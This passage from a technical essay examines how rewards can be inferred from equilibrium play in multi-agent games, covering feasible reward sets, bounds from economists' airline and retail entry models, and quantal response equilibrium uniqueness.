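As worded, the proposition covers every algorithm that returns non-constant feasible rewards, but the proof only gives one bad reward function, and some algorithms avoid the problem. For example, when the experts play a pure equilibrium, an algorithm could give each player a reward of 1 for taking the expert's action in the current state and 0 for any other action. Copying the expert is then each player's only optimal policy, whatever the others do, so the recovered game has a single equilibrium. This is the demonstrated equilibrium, and its Nash gap in the true game is zero. The proof therefore shows only that feasibility alone does not rule out bad reward functions.

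### Rewards that fit one set of partners

Freihaut and Ramponi suggest that future work develop an algorithm that guarantees the observed equilibrium is the only one under the recovered rewards. The bonus for copying already does this for pure equilibria, but it contains no more information than the cloned policy. In the altered grid, it would keep rewarding a player for walking into the new obstacle, because it doesn't depend on the goal. The bonus doesn't work for mixed equilibria, because players who randomise must be indifferent between the actions they use. The suggested algorithm would therefore need to restrict the rewards further to make them useful under new rules.

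Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that rewards can explain the players' behaviour and still misrepresent the game. Their method runs single-agent inverse reinforcement learning on one player at a time, holding the others at their demonstrated policies, so it doesn't have to solve a game during training. In a normal-form game with $n$ players, if the experts are in exact equilibrium and the single-agent step matches the expert's payoff to within $\epsilon$ under every reward function considered, the learned policies have a Nash gap of at most $2n\epsilon$. The guarantee doesn't extend to most Markov games, where players affect one another's transitions.

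They tested the method anyway on a simulated chase, in which one player tries to reach a landmark and the other tries to keep it away. The learned policies had an estimated Nash gap of 0.067, compared with 0.011 for the experts, 0.032 for behavioural cloning and about 41 for random play. But the first player's average return fell from −3.84 with the experts to −6.50. The learned policies were close to an equilibrium, though apparently a worse one for that player.

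In one version of chicken, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight gains 1 and the one who swerves loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each. In the demonstration, the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. Fu and colleagues allowed only rewards that ignore the other driver's action, and the method gave the second driver 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving. The second driver would therefore also earn 0.267 in a head-on crash. These rewards fit the demonstration but leave out the crash penalty that made the first driver swerve.

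To measure this kind of error, they ask how well a player could do against any opponents, not just the demonstrated ones. For every policy $\pi_{-i}$ of the other players, the player's best payoff under the learned reward $\hat r_i$ should be close to its best payoff under the true reward:

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i}\hat r_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\max_{\pi_i}r_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big|<\epsilon.$$

The chicken rewards fail this test. Against an opponent who always goes straight, the second driver's best option is to swerve and lose 1, but the learned rewards imply a payoff of 0.267. However, the test is stricter than necessary, because the true payoffs plus a large constant would also fail it, even though the constant wouldn't change anyone's choices.

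### Observing more than one equilibrium

Other equilibria of the same game can supply the missing comparisons. For the first hunter in the stag hunt, define

$$d_S=r_1(\text{Stag},\text{Stag})-r_1(\text{Hare},\text{Stag}),\qquad d_H=r_1(\text{Hare},\text{Hare})-r_1(\text{Stag},\text{Hare}).$$

Here $d_S$ is the first hunter's gain from matching a partner who hunts stag, and $d_H$ is the gain from matching one who hunts hare. Their true values are 1 and 3. Seeing both players hunt stag shows only that $d_S\ge0$. Seeing both hunt hare as well shows that $d_H\ge0$, which rules out both of the recovered games in the tables above. In the mixed equilibrium, the partner hunts stag with probability 3/4 and the first hunter is indifferent between stag and hare, so $\tfrac34 d_S=\tfrac14 d_H$, or $d_H=3d_S$. Unless both gains are zero, the three equilibria together determine the first hunter's best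 response to any partner.

Even then, the learner can't tell which equilibrium is better for the players. Suppose each hunter's payoff rises by 2 whenever the partner hunts hare. Best responses don't change, so the game keeps the same three equilibria, but each hunter now gets 5 when both hunt hare and 4 when both hunt stag.

Freihaut and Ramponi propose a smaller feasible set, containing only rewards that support every equilibrium of the true game. They acknowledge that finding even one equilibrium is computationally intractable in general. More fundamentally, an imitation learner doesn't know the true rewards it would need to calculate the equilibria, so it has to observe the equilibria instead.

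Pooled demonstrations can help here, although they harmed the cloned drivers. If the learner can separate the clips from the two countries, and the payoffs are the same in both, it learns that matching the other driver is at least as good as mismatching on either side of the road. That rules out a game in which each driver earns 1 for being on the left. But if hidden roadworks explain the difference between the clips, the learner would combine comparisons from two different games.

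The learner can also get new comparisons by watching the same player against different opponents, as Fu and colleagues suggest. A learner that controls one hunter can commit to hunting stag with a known probability and see what the partner does. A partner who always best-responds switches from hare to stag when that probability passes 3/4, which again gives $d_H=3d_S$.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this kind of experiment in one-step games where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with some noise. They prove that in some games, no amount of data from a single pair of policies lets the leader guarantee a near-optimal policy with probability above one half. Their algorithm instead chooses leader policies that make the follower's responses informative about its rewards, which a learner with only recordings can't do. If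 the follower's rewards are a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the leader's loss after $K$ interactions is of order $d/\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that dependence on $K$ in the worst case.

Another option is to allow fewer reward functions from the start. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the only unknown in a bidder's payoff is their valuation of the item. Bidding that valuation is a best response whatever the others do, and if everyone does so, the bids reveal the valuations. Fu and colleagues recovered valuations in simulated auctions and used them to predict behaviour against new bidders.

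However, this depends on which equilibrium the bidders play. If the item is worth 10 to one bidder and 5 to another, it is also an equilibrium for the first to bid 0 and the second to bid 20. The second wins and pays nothing, while the first would have to pay 20 to win. A learner that treated these bids as valuations would get both wrong.

### How many observations the feasible set requires

A learner can try to estimate the whole set of feasible reward functions instead of choosing one, much as economists bound payoffs that their data don't determine. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) derives how much data this takes in two-player normal-form games with payoffs between −1 and 1. The learner sees independent draws from one fixed equilibrium. Its estimate has error at most $\epsilon$ if every payoff table in the true set has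 a counterpart in the estimated set, and vice versa, with no entry differing by more than $\epsilon$.

For exact equilibria, no finite amount of data is enough in general. Suppose one hunter always hunts stag. If the partner also always hunts stag, the partner's payoff from stag must be at least as high as from hare. If the partner instead hunts hare once in a million times, an exact equilibrium requires the two payoffs to be equal. The feasible sets are therefore far apart. Payoffs of 1 for stag and −1 for hare belong to the first set, but at least one of them would have to change by at least 1 to reach the second. Yet the recordings will probably look identical unless the learner has about a million observations, and a rarer exception would take even more.

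The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has probability at least $q_{\min}$. With $A$ actions per player and an allowed failure probability of $p$, the number of observations required is then of order

$$\frac{\log(1/p)}{\log\big(1/(1-q_{\min})\big)}+\frac{A+\log(1/p)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The first term accounts for the observations needed to find out which actions the players use. If an action has probability 0.01, it takes about 300 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The second term accounts for the observations needed to estimate the action frequencies accurately. A simple method achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. It counts how often each player takes each action and returns every payoff table for which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

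The learner can also avoid the impossibility by allowing approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. For small $\epsilon$, the best possible rate is then of order

$$\frac{A+\log(1/p)}{\alpha\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Halving $\alpha$ doubles the data required, because the result depends on the exact frequency of rare actions. Suppose $\alpha=0.01$ and a player has two actions against an opponent who always plays the same action. An action the player uses 1% of the time can be worse than the other by at most 1, since a larger difference would make the average loss exceed 0.01. An action used 0.5% of the time can be worse by 2, the largest difference possible with these payoffs. Barbara and colleagues point out that a learner can use this weaker requirement even when the experts play an exact equilibrium, because the larger set of payoffs it allows still contains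 the experts' true payoffs.

These rates measure how quickly an estimate approaches the feasible set, not how large that set is. Even with unlimited observations of two stag hunters, the set contains the true stag hunt, both recovered games, and every constant payoff table.

### Reproducing play without recovering the true game

For some purposes, it may be enough to find any game that explains the observations. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024) describe a game by parameters $\theta$ and look for values under which the observed policies are an equilibrium. They don't try to identify the true parameters, which they note is impossible unless parameters and equilibria correspond one to one.

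Their method looks for the parameters that leave players with the least to gain from deviating:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\pi'}\ \sum_i\Big[V_i^\theta(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^E)-V_i^\theta(\pi^E)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is player $i$'s gain from switching to $\pi_i'$ while the others follow the experts. The minimum is zero when the observed policies are an equilibrium for some allowed $\theta$. Because the policies to explain are fixed, this problem can be much easier than finding an equilibrium. For instance, if payoffs are linear in the parameters, each deviation adds a linear constraint on $\theta$, so the solutions form a convex set even when the game's equilibria do not. Goktas and colleagues prove that their algorithm runs in polynomial time for finite normal-form games and for a large class of Markov games. For Markov games, it needs a simulator that returns rewards and transition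 probabilities along with their gradients.

When the learner has recordings instead of the experts' policies, it can look for a simulacrum, which is a set of parameters and an equilibrium of the resulting game that together reproduce the observations on average. The observations can be incomplete, such as market prices without the individual bids. This problem is harder than learning from the policies, and the method is guaranteed to find only a locally optimal solution. On data from Spanish electricity markets, the method predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting technique.

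A simulacrum avoids the failure in Freihaut and Ramponi's proof because the learner keeps the equilibrium that matches the data, instead of passing the rewards alone to a second algorithm that might pick a different equilibrium. But reproducing the data doesn't determine what would happen under new rules. For two stag hunters, the true game and both recovered games would all qualify. If a new rule forced one hunter to hunt hare, the other would switch to hare in the true game but keep hunting stag in both recovered games.

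## Bounding payoffs when the selection rule is unknown

Economists often estimate what firms earn in a market by looking at which firms entered. Their records cover many markets with different costs and demand, some of which have more than one equilibrium. The economists don't know the selection rule, which determines the equilibrium the firms play, but they can still look for the set of all payoffs that could have produced the records under some selection rule. This set is similar to a feasible reward set, but economists work it out from how often each outcome occurs, so they don't need to know the players' equilibrium policies.

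### Incomplete models

*Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) discusses an example from Jovanovic (1989) that amounts to a stag hunt with random costs. Two players each decide whether to join a project. Joining costs each player a random amount between 0 and 1, which both players see, and pays $\Delta<1$ if the other player joins too. Both staying out is always an equilibrium. Both joining is also an equilibrium when neither cost exceeds $\Delta$, which happens with probability $\Delta^2$.

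Suppose both players join in 25% of the records. Then $\Delta^2$ must be at least 0.25, so $\Delta$ is at least 0.5. But $\Delta$ could also be 0.9, in which case both joining would be an equilibrium in 81% of games and the players would select it in about 31% of those. More records would make the 25% figure more precise, but $\Delta$ could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls a model incomplete if in some cases it predicts several outcomes without determining which one occurs, and incoherent if in some cases it predicts no outcome. Payoffs are partially identified when the data narrow them to a range instead of a single value. The identified set contains every payoff value that some selection rule could reconcile with the observed frequencies.

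### Two firms deciding whether to enter

Suppose firm $i$ earns $u_i$ if it enters a market alone, $u_i-\Delta_i$ if its rival also enters, and 0 if it stays out. The draws $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Both firms see these draws, but the economist does not. If the firms play only pure equilibria, there are four cases.

| Draws | Equilibria | Probability |
|---|---|---|
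| $u_1\ge\Delta_1,\ u_2\ge\Delta_2$ | Both enter | $(1-\Delta_1)(1-\Delta_2)$ |
| $u_1\ge\Delta_1,\ u_2<\Delta_2$ | Firm 1 alone | $(1-\Delta_1)\Delta_2$ |
| $u_1<\Delta_1,\ u_2\ge\Delta_2$ | Firm 2 alone | $\Delta_1(1-\Delta_2)$ |
| $u_1<\Delta_1,\ u_2<\Delta_2$ | Either firm alone | $\Delta_1\Delta_2$ |

Firm 1 must enter alone in the second case and may do so in the fourth. The probability that it enters alone is therefore at least $(1-\Delta_1)\Delta_2$ and at most $(1-\Delta_1)\Delta_2+\Delta_1\Delta_2=\Delta_2$.

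Suppose both firms enter in 25% of markets, firm 1 enters alone in 40%, and firm 2 enters alone in 35%. The payoffs must then satisfy

$$(1-\Delta_1)(1-\Delta_2)=0.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-\Delta_1)\Delta_2\le0.40\le\Delta_2.$$

The equation implies $(1-\Delta_1)\Delta_2=(1-\Delta_1)-0.25$, so the first inequality gives $\Delta_1\ge0.35$. The second inequality gives $1-\Delta_2\le0.60$, so $1-\Delta_1$ must be at least $0.25/0.60$, or about 0.42, and $\Delta_1$ is at most about 0.58. For each $\Delta_1$ in this range, the equation fixes $\Delta_2=1-0.25/(1-\Delta_1)$, which falls from 0.62 to 0.40 as $\Delta_1$ rises. Firm 2's frequency adds no further restriction, because the three frequencies sum to 1.

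Some conclusions hold throughout the identified set. Competition lowers firm 1's payoff by at least 0.35 and firm 2's by at least 0.40, and the two losses add up to between 0.965 and 1, but the data don't show which firm loses more. Either firm could have been the only entrant in 21.5% to 25% of markets.

Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, extend these bounds to games with more players. For every outcome $y$, the payoffs must satisfy

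$$\Pr(y\text{ is the only equilibrium})\ \le\ \Pr(y\text{ occurs})\ \le\ \Pr(y\text{ is an equilibrium}).$$

The selection rule can differ between markets and depend on things the economist can't see. For two-firm entry games with pure equilibria, these inequalities give exactly the identified set. In larger games, they can also allow payoffs that no selection rule could reconcile with the data (Molinari 2020, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*).

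Suppose outcomes A and B are the equilibria in half of all markets, and C and D are the equilibria in the other half. Each outcome could then occur anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time. Frequencies of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% satisfy the bounds on each individual outcome, but A and B together can't account for 80% of outcomes when they are possible in only half the markets. Finding the exact identified set requires checking every combination of outcomes.

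### Counting entrants or assuming a rule

The two equilibria in the last row of the table differ in which firm enters, but each has exactly one entrant. An economist can therefore avoid the selection problem by modelling only the number of entrants. In this example, this leaves one equation, $(1-\Delta_1)(1-\Delta_2)=0.25$. If competition hurts both firms equally, each $\Delta$ is 0.5. Without that assumption, $\Delta_1$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.75. This range is wider than before because the economist no longer uses data on which firm entered.

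This strategy depends on finding something that all the equilibria share. Ciliberto and Tamer point out that if firms differ enough, even the number of firms can vary, with one large firm in one equilibrium and two small firms in another. The problem is worse in the driving game, where combining the two pure equilibria into one event, "the drivers match", gives an event that always happens, so observing it gives no information about payoffs.

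Another strategy is to assume a selection rule. Applied to the same three frequencies, different rules give different payoffs:

| Rule when either firm could enter alone | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 always enters | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| The firm with the higher draw enters | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| A fair coin decides | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Firm 1 always enters | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Every row reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, so we can't tell from the data which rule is right. Even the firm that suffers more from competition differs between the first and last rows. An economist could estimate the rule along with the payoffs, but that requires more variation in the data and further assumptions about what the rule depends on. De Paula also warns that an estimated rule may not hold after a policy change, since anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can lead them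 to play it.

Bounds require neither common features nor a selection rule, but they give a less precise answer. Data on a variable that affects only one firm can narrow them. Suppose some markets offer firm 2 a subsidy so large that it enters whatever firm 1 does. Firm 1 then faces an ordinary single-agent decision and enters with probability $1-\Delta_1$. If it enters 52% of these markets, $\Delta_1$ is 0.48. Tamer proved a general version of this result, which relies on extreme values of a variable that affects only one player. Such values can be hard to find. De Paula's nearest example is long air routes, which the discount carrier Southwest is unlikely to serve.

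### Assuming that the data come from one equilibrium

When players have private information about their payoffs, economists often assume that players play the same equilibrium in all games with the same observed conditions. Economists don't need to know which equilibrium it is. They first estimate how often each player takes each action, then find payoffs that make those frequencies best responses to one another. The first step is essentially behavioural cloning, and the second is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

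Methods based on estimated choice probabilities are attractive because they do not require computing the game's equilibria. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) note in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* that these methods can handle Markov games much more complex than those economists can usually solve.

One of De Paula's numerical examples can show what happens when the assumption is false. Two players each decide whether to adopt a technology. Adopting pays −3.5, plus 10.5 if the other player also adopts, plus a private random amount with a standard logistic distribution. In a symmetric equilibrium, the probability $p$ that each player adopts must satisfy

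$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,3.5-10.5p}}.$$

The solutions are about 0.047, 0.204 and 0.999. Suppose half the markets play the first equilibrium and half play the last. The pooled adoption rate is then 0.523, which doesn't describe the players in any market. An economist who knows the −3.5 and solves for the benefit of joint adoption gets

$$\frac{\log(0.523/0.477)+3.5}{0.523}\approx6.9,$$

well below the true 10.5. Collecting more markets of both kinds would not correct the error.

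The assumption that markets share an equilibrium is most plausible when they are close geographically or culturally, because their players are likely to share a convention. With long records from each market, the economist can estimate each one separately and needs the equilibrium to stay the same only within a market. The tests for pooled equilibria described earlier can also help. Even if only one equilibrium is played under each set of conditions, estimators often average over similar conditions, and these averages mix two equilibria near any point where the selected equilibrium changes abruptly.

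### Airline markets

Ciliberto and Tamer applied their bounds to 2001 data on 2,742 US airline markets, where a market is a trip between two airports. They modelled American, Delta, United and Southwest individually, grouped the rest into medium-sized airlines and small low-cost carriers, and treated each group as one player. With six players that each enter or stay out, a market has 64 possible outcomes.

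They first assumed that every carrier has the same effect on its rivals, which makes the number of entrants unique, and then let the effects differ. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each carrier's presence changes a rival's profit. The units are arbitrary but the same in every row.

| Carrier present | Effect on a rival's profit |
|---|---|
| American | −10.9 to −8.8 |
| Delta | −10.0 to −8.6 |
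| United | −10.1 to −4.9 |
| Medium-sized airlines | −11.5 to −9.4 |
| Southwest | −12.9 to −11.0 |
| Small low-cost carriers | −19.6 to −14.6 |

The intervals for small low-cost carriers and American don't overlap, so the finding that low-cost carriers hurt rivals more doesn't depend on a selection rule. In simulations of the estimated model, 95% of markets had equilibria with different sets of carriers. In 52%, the number of carriers also differed between equilibria, so counting entrants would not have avoided the problem of multiple equilibria there.

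The bounds still depend on the rest of the model, including the assumed form of profits and of their unobserved part. The observed outcome was among the model's predicted equilibria in only about a third of markets, which is a reason to be cautious about the estimates.

Ciliberto and Tamer also used a version of the model to predict the effect of repealing the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field. They estimated that repeal would reduce the probability that a market from this airport had no service by 0.64. This prediction doesn't depend on the selection rule. Competition lowers profits in the estimated model, so if an empty market is an equilibrium, it is the only one. Predictions about individual carriers do depend on the rule, so they give upper limits for these. Of the newly served markets, Southwest could serve up to 47%, American up to 46% and Delta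 up to 50%.

### Computing bounds faster

Bounds take a lot of computation in large games. For each candidate set of payoffs, the usual method simulates many draws of the unobserved profits and finds all the equilibria for each draw. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (Koh, 2026) reduces the computation by keeping only the upper bounds, which require that no outcome occur more often than it is an equilibrium. An outcome is an equilibrium if each player's action is a best response to the others' actions, which can be checked without finding any other equilibria.

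If the unobserved payoffs have a standard logit form and are independent across players, the probability that an outcome is an equilibrium is a simple product of single-player choice probabilities. The payoffs that satisfy all the checks then form a convex set, so an optimiser can find the largest and smallest value of each parameter directly. A shock common to all players complicates this, but the set remains convex for any fixed size of the shock.

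In the two-firm entry game, the upper bounds alone require $\Delta_1\ge0.35$, $\Delta_2\ge0.40$ and $(1-\Delta_1)(1-\Delta_2)\ge0.25$. Each firm's loss has the same range as before, but the two losses no longer have to satisfy an equation linking them. For example, losses of 0.40 and 0.45 now satisfy the conditions, even though both firms would then enter 33% of markets instead of 25%.

Koh tested the method on the entry decisions of the discount chains Walmart and Kmart in 2,065 US counties. The table shows the estimated effect of a rival's presence, measured in standard deviations of the unobserved payoff.

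| Method | Effect of a rival |
|---|---|
| Count entrants | −0.38 |
| More profitable chain moves first | −0.12 |
| Walmart moves first | −0.11 |
| Kmart moves first | −0.12 |
| Upper bounds only | −0.95 to 0 |
| Approximation to the full set of bounds | −0.86 to −0.10 |

The three selection rules give almost the same answer, but the bounds allow an effect several times as large. Some of that width does not come from the unknown selection rule, because the last two rows are 99% confidence ranges and their model also allows a shock common to both chains. Koh imposed the zero in the fifth row as a limit, so only the last row provides evidence that competition reduces profits. Even that range may be too narrow, because the search that produced it could have missed extreme values.

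The upper bounds took 112 seconds to compute. The approximation to the full set took 3.9 hours, even though it searched only the region the faster method had already found. Koh also applied the faster method to three burger chains, each choosing between no outlets, one outlet, and two or more in each of 55,158 urban neighbourhoods. That game has 27 possible outcomes, and the calculation took 79 minutes on six processors.

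### What an imitator can do with bounds

Suppose a learner runs firm 1 in the two-firm entry game and sees both firms' draws. If firm 1's draw is above 0.58, entering is the best response whatever firm 2 does, for every value of $\Delta_1$ in the identified set. If the draw is below 0.35, firm 1 should enter only if firm 2 stays out. For draws in between, the bounds don't determine whether firm 1 should enter when firm 2 does.

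Knowing $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ exactly would answer that question, but it wouldn't give the learner a complete policy. When both draws are below these losses, either firm could be the only entrant, and the payoffs don't determine which one enters. Two learned firms that expect different equilibria would either both enter at a loss or both stay out, as with incompatible conventions in the driving game.

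Most imitation learners would struggle to calculate even these bounds. The entry example uses many games whose payoffs vary according to a known distribution. Recordings of a single game with fixed, unknown payoffs lack this variation, so a learner can infer little from the frequency of each outcome about how much the players gain or lose.

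## Modelling experts as noisy players

The payoff bounds above need many games with different payoffs. A recording of one game with fixed payoffs can offer another kind of variation if the players sometimes make mistakes. If players make a mistake less often when it reduces their payoff more, the frequency of each mistake indicates how much payoff it loses. Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, builds this idea into a model of a whole game. This equilibrium is unique in some games but not always in the driving game, so it doesn't always settle which equilibrium the experts played, although papers on learning rewards often describe it as unique.

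### The logit formula

Suppose a player knows the expected payoff $u(a)$ of each action, given what the others do, and also receives a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of the player's policy times a temperature $\tau$. Entropy is zero for a player who always takes the same action and highest for one who chooses uniformly. The player therefore maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a)-\tau\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

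A small increase in $\pi(a)$ changes this total at the rate $u(a)-\tau\log\pi(a)-\tau$. At the maximum the rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise the player could gain by moving probability from one action to another. So $\tau\log\pi(a)$ equals $u(a)$ plus a constant, and

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{u(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{u(a')/\tau}}.$$

A hunter whose partner always hunts stag gets 4 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. At a temperature of 0.5, this hunter mistakenly hunts hare 12% of the time. At 0.1, the mistake happens about once in 22,000 hunts.

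The formula also applies to players who don't enjoy randomness but misjudge costs. In *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022) model players who perceive the cost of each action with an independent error and choose the action with the lowest perceived cost. The errors come from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail. The resulting choice frequencies are the same as with the entropy bonus.

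In a quantal response equilibrium, the formula holds for all players at once, and each $u(a)$ accounts for the other players' noise. In a Markov game, the formula holds in every state, with an action's long-run value replacing its immediate payoff.

A quantal response equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium when the temperature is low. Each policy maximises payoff plus bonus, so no deviation can raise the payoff by more than the bonus the player already has. In a one-step game with $A$ actions, this bonus is at most $\tau\log A$. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *DICE* that the total bonus in a discounted game is at most $\tau\log A/(1-\gamma)$. For four actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and a temperature of 0.01, this limits the Nash gap to about 1.4 out of a possible 200. They also prove that as the temperature falls to zero, any limit point of the quantal response equilibria is a Nash equilibrium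 of the game without noise.

Noisy experts give every action positive probability, so they eventually visit every state that a deviator could reach. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that such experts automatically meet the coverage condition that imitation requires. In the zero-sum entry game at a temperature of 0.5, the entrant enters by mistake in about 12% of games and the incumbent almost always fights, so a learner would soon see the missing reply. At a temperature of 0.1, entry happens about once in 22,000 games, so coverage exists in principle, but a learner would need a very large dataset to benefit from it.

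In the original entry game, noise removes the demonstrated equilibrium. An incumbent that sometimes faces entry earns more by accommodating, so it fights less than half the time. Entering is then worth more than 0.5, so the entrant enters more often than not. A learner that sees the entrant nearly always stay out therefore can't explain the behaviour as a quantal response equilibrium.

### When the equilibrium is unique

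In the driving game, a driver whose partner keeps left with probability $q$ gets $q$ from going left and $1-q$ from going right. The logit formula gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2q-1)/\tau}}.$$

Since $p$ rises with $q$, and the same formula applies to the other driver, both must keep left with the same probability in equilibrium. A probability of 1/2 always works. The slope of the curve there is $1/(2\tau)$. If the slope is greater than 1, the curve has two more points where $p=q$, one where both drivers usually keep left and one where both usually keep right. Otherwise, it has no others.

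| Temperature | Equilibrium probabilities of keeping left | Drivers match under the left convention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.5, 0.99995 | 99.99% |
| 0.25 | 0.02, 0.5, 0.98 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 0.14, 0.5, 0.86 | 75% |
| 0.45 | 0.24, 0.5, 0.76 | 64% |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | No convention exists |

The equilibrium is therefore unique only at temperatures of 0.5 or more, where each driver chooses between the two options with equal probability. If a group of drivers who know these payoffs has any convention, its temperature must be below 0.5, and the opposite convention is then an equilibrium too, so a learner cannot rely on uniqueness to identify the convention.

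The stag hunt loses a convention in a similar way. Below a temperature of about 0.28, it has three equilibria, and just below that point, both players hunt stag about 93% of the time in one of them. Just above it, there is only one equilibrium, in which both players hunt hare more than 99.9% of the time. Assuming enough noise for a unique equilibrium therefore means assuming that the hunters don't cooperate.

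Zero-sum games are different, as a short calculation shows. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the two players' payoff tables, and suppose that $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are both quantal response equilibria. Taking logarithms of the logit formulas and combining them gives

$$(x-x')^\top(U_1+U_2)(y-y')=\tau\Big[(x-x')\cdot(\log x-\log x')+(y-y')\cdot(\log y-\log y')\Big].$$

The logarithm is increasing, so the right-hand side is positive unless the two equilibria are identical. In a zero-sum game, $U_1+U_2=0$, so the left-hand side is zero and there is only one equilibrium at any positive temperature. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* treats the same equilibrium as the solution of a single max-min problem that adds one player's entropy to the objective and subtracts the other's.

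In other games the left-hand side can be positive, and uniqueness then depends on the temperature. McKelvey and Palfrey likewise proved uniqueness only for play that is noisy enough. Xie and colleagues give a condition for Markov games in which players also have private information, and allow different temperatures for different players and situations. Their constant $L_c$ measures how strongly players' incentives reinforce one another, and the equilibrium is unique if every temperature exceeds $L_c$. For a one-step game with two players, $L_c$ is the largest possible ratio of the left-hand side above to

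$$\|x-x'\|_1^2+\|y-y'\|_1^2.$$

In the driving game this ratio is at most 0.5, so the condition gives the same threshold as the table. It gives zero for zero-sum games. The driving game is fully cooperative and has $L_c=0.5$, although Xie and colleagues describe $L_c=0$ as the fully cooperative case.

The other condition is easier to calculate but gives a much weaker guarantee. For two players with rewards between −1 and 1, it requires a temperature above $(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is 2 for a one-step game, four times the driving game's true threshold, and 10,100 for $\gamma=0.99$. When $\gamma=0.99$, the values of two actions can differ by at most 200, so the guarantee covers only players who choose almost uniformly, with any action at most about 2% more likely than another.

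Xie and colleagues developed the theory to keep teams of language models from switching between ways of working together. Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, their method outperformed comparable ones by an average of 4.3 percentage points when it adjusted prompts and 8.5 when it fine-tuned the models. They treat the uniqueness condition mainly as a design principle, because it can be too conservative for systems of that size. The gains therefore don't show that the teams had only one equilibrium.

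Yu and colleagues give a condition that guarantees exactly one equilibrium at every positive temperature. They write the expected costs of player $i$'s actions as $b_i+\sum_j C_{ij}x_j$, where $x_j$ is player $j$'s policy, and collect the tables $C_{ij}$ into one large matrix $C$. The condition is that $C+C^\top$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $z^\top(C+C^\top)z$ is never negative. But in an ordinary two-player game, a player's own policy doesn't change the cost of their own actions, so $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are zero. The condition then holds only if the costs that depend on both players' actions cancel exactly, which is the zero-sum case again, apart from costs that depend only on a player's own action.

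The restriction matters less for their purpose, which is to design tolls and subsidies that lead players to avoid collisions or share resources fairly. A planner who sets the costs can choose ones that meet the condition, whereas an imitation learner has to accept whatever game the experts were playing.

Freihaut and Ramponi say that entropy regularisation gives general Markov games a unique equilibrium, without a condition on the temperature. The driving game is a counterexample, because it has more than one equilibrium at temperature 0.25. Their method for recovering rewards can still work, because the logit formula holds at whichever equilibrium the experts played. But a learner that recovers the driving game perfectly and then computes an equilibrium at the same temperature may find a different one from the experts' and drive on the wrong side of the road.

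### Uniqueness by mixing conventions

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lantao Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) had earlier made the model of the experts unique in another way, by proposing the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In this equilibrium's definition, the players repeatedly take turns choosing an action, and each applies the logit formula to the others' current actions instead of averaging over their policies. After many turns, the joint action follows a single long-run distribution, regardless of the starting point. The method uses this distribution to model the experts' play, and uses adversarial training to fit rewards to how each player's action depends on the others' actions.

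In the driving game at a temperature of 0.25, each new choice matches the other driver's current side with probability 0.98. In the long run, both drivers are on the left 49% of the time, both are on the right 49% of the time, and they are on different sides 2% of the time. This distribution is unique because it contains both conventions. It resembles the evenly pooled clips from two countries, and could help estimate rewards from such data. But drivers who choose at the same moment can't condition on each other's choice, and if each samples from their own marginal distribution, each again picks left or right with equal probability.

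### What noisy play reveals about rewards

An exact equilibrium gives only inequalities: the expert's action is at least as good as the alternatives. Noisy play gives equations. If the opponent's policy is $y$ and the player's is $x$, the logit formula implies

$$\sum_b y(b)\big[r(a,b)-r(a',b)\big]=\tau\log\frac{x(a)}{x(a')}.$$

If the temperature is known, the frequencies on the right determine how much better one action is than another, averaged over the opponent's actions. They don't determine the individual rewards that make up each average, or a constant added to every action's average reward.

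Take drivers at a temperature of 0.25 who keep left with probability 0.98. Let $d_L$ be what a driver gains by matching a partner on the left, and $d_R$ the gain from matching one on the right. Both are really 1. Before rounding the probabilities, the recording gives one equation,

$$0.979\,d_L-0.021\,d_R=0.958.$$

The true values satisfy this condition, but so do $d_L=0.958$ and $d_R=-0.958$, which describe a driver who earns 0.958 for being on the left no matter what the partner does. However many recordings we have from the left convention, they can't distinguish the two sets of rewards. Yet if the partner always drove on the right, a driver with the true rewards would keep left only 2% of the time, while one with the alternative rewards would keep left 98% of the time.

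Recordings from the right-hand convention add the mirror-image equation, and the two equations together give $d_L=d_R=1$. As with exact equilibria, the learner must first separate the two conventions, and must be correct in assuming that the payoffs and the temperature are the same in both countries.

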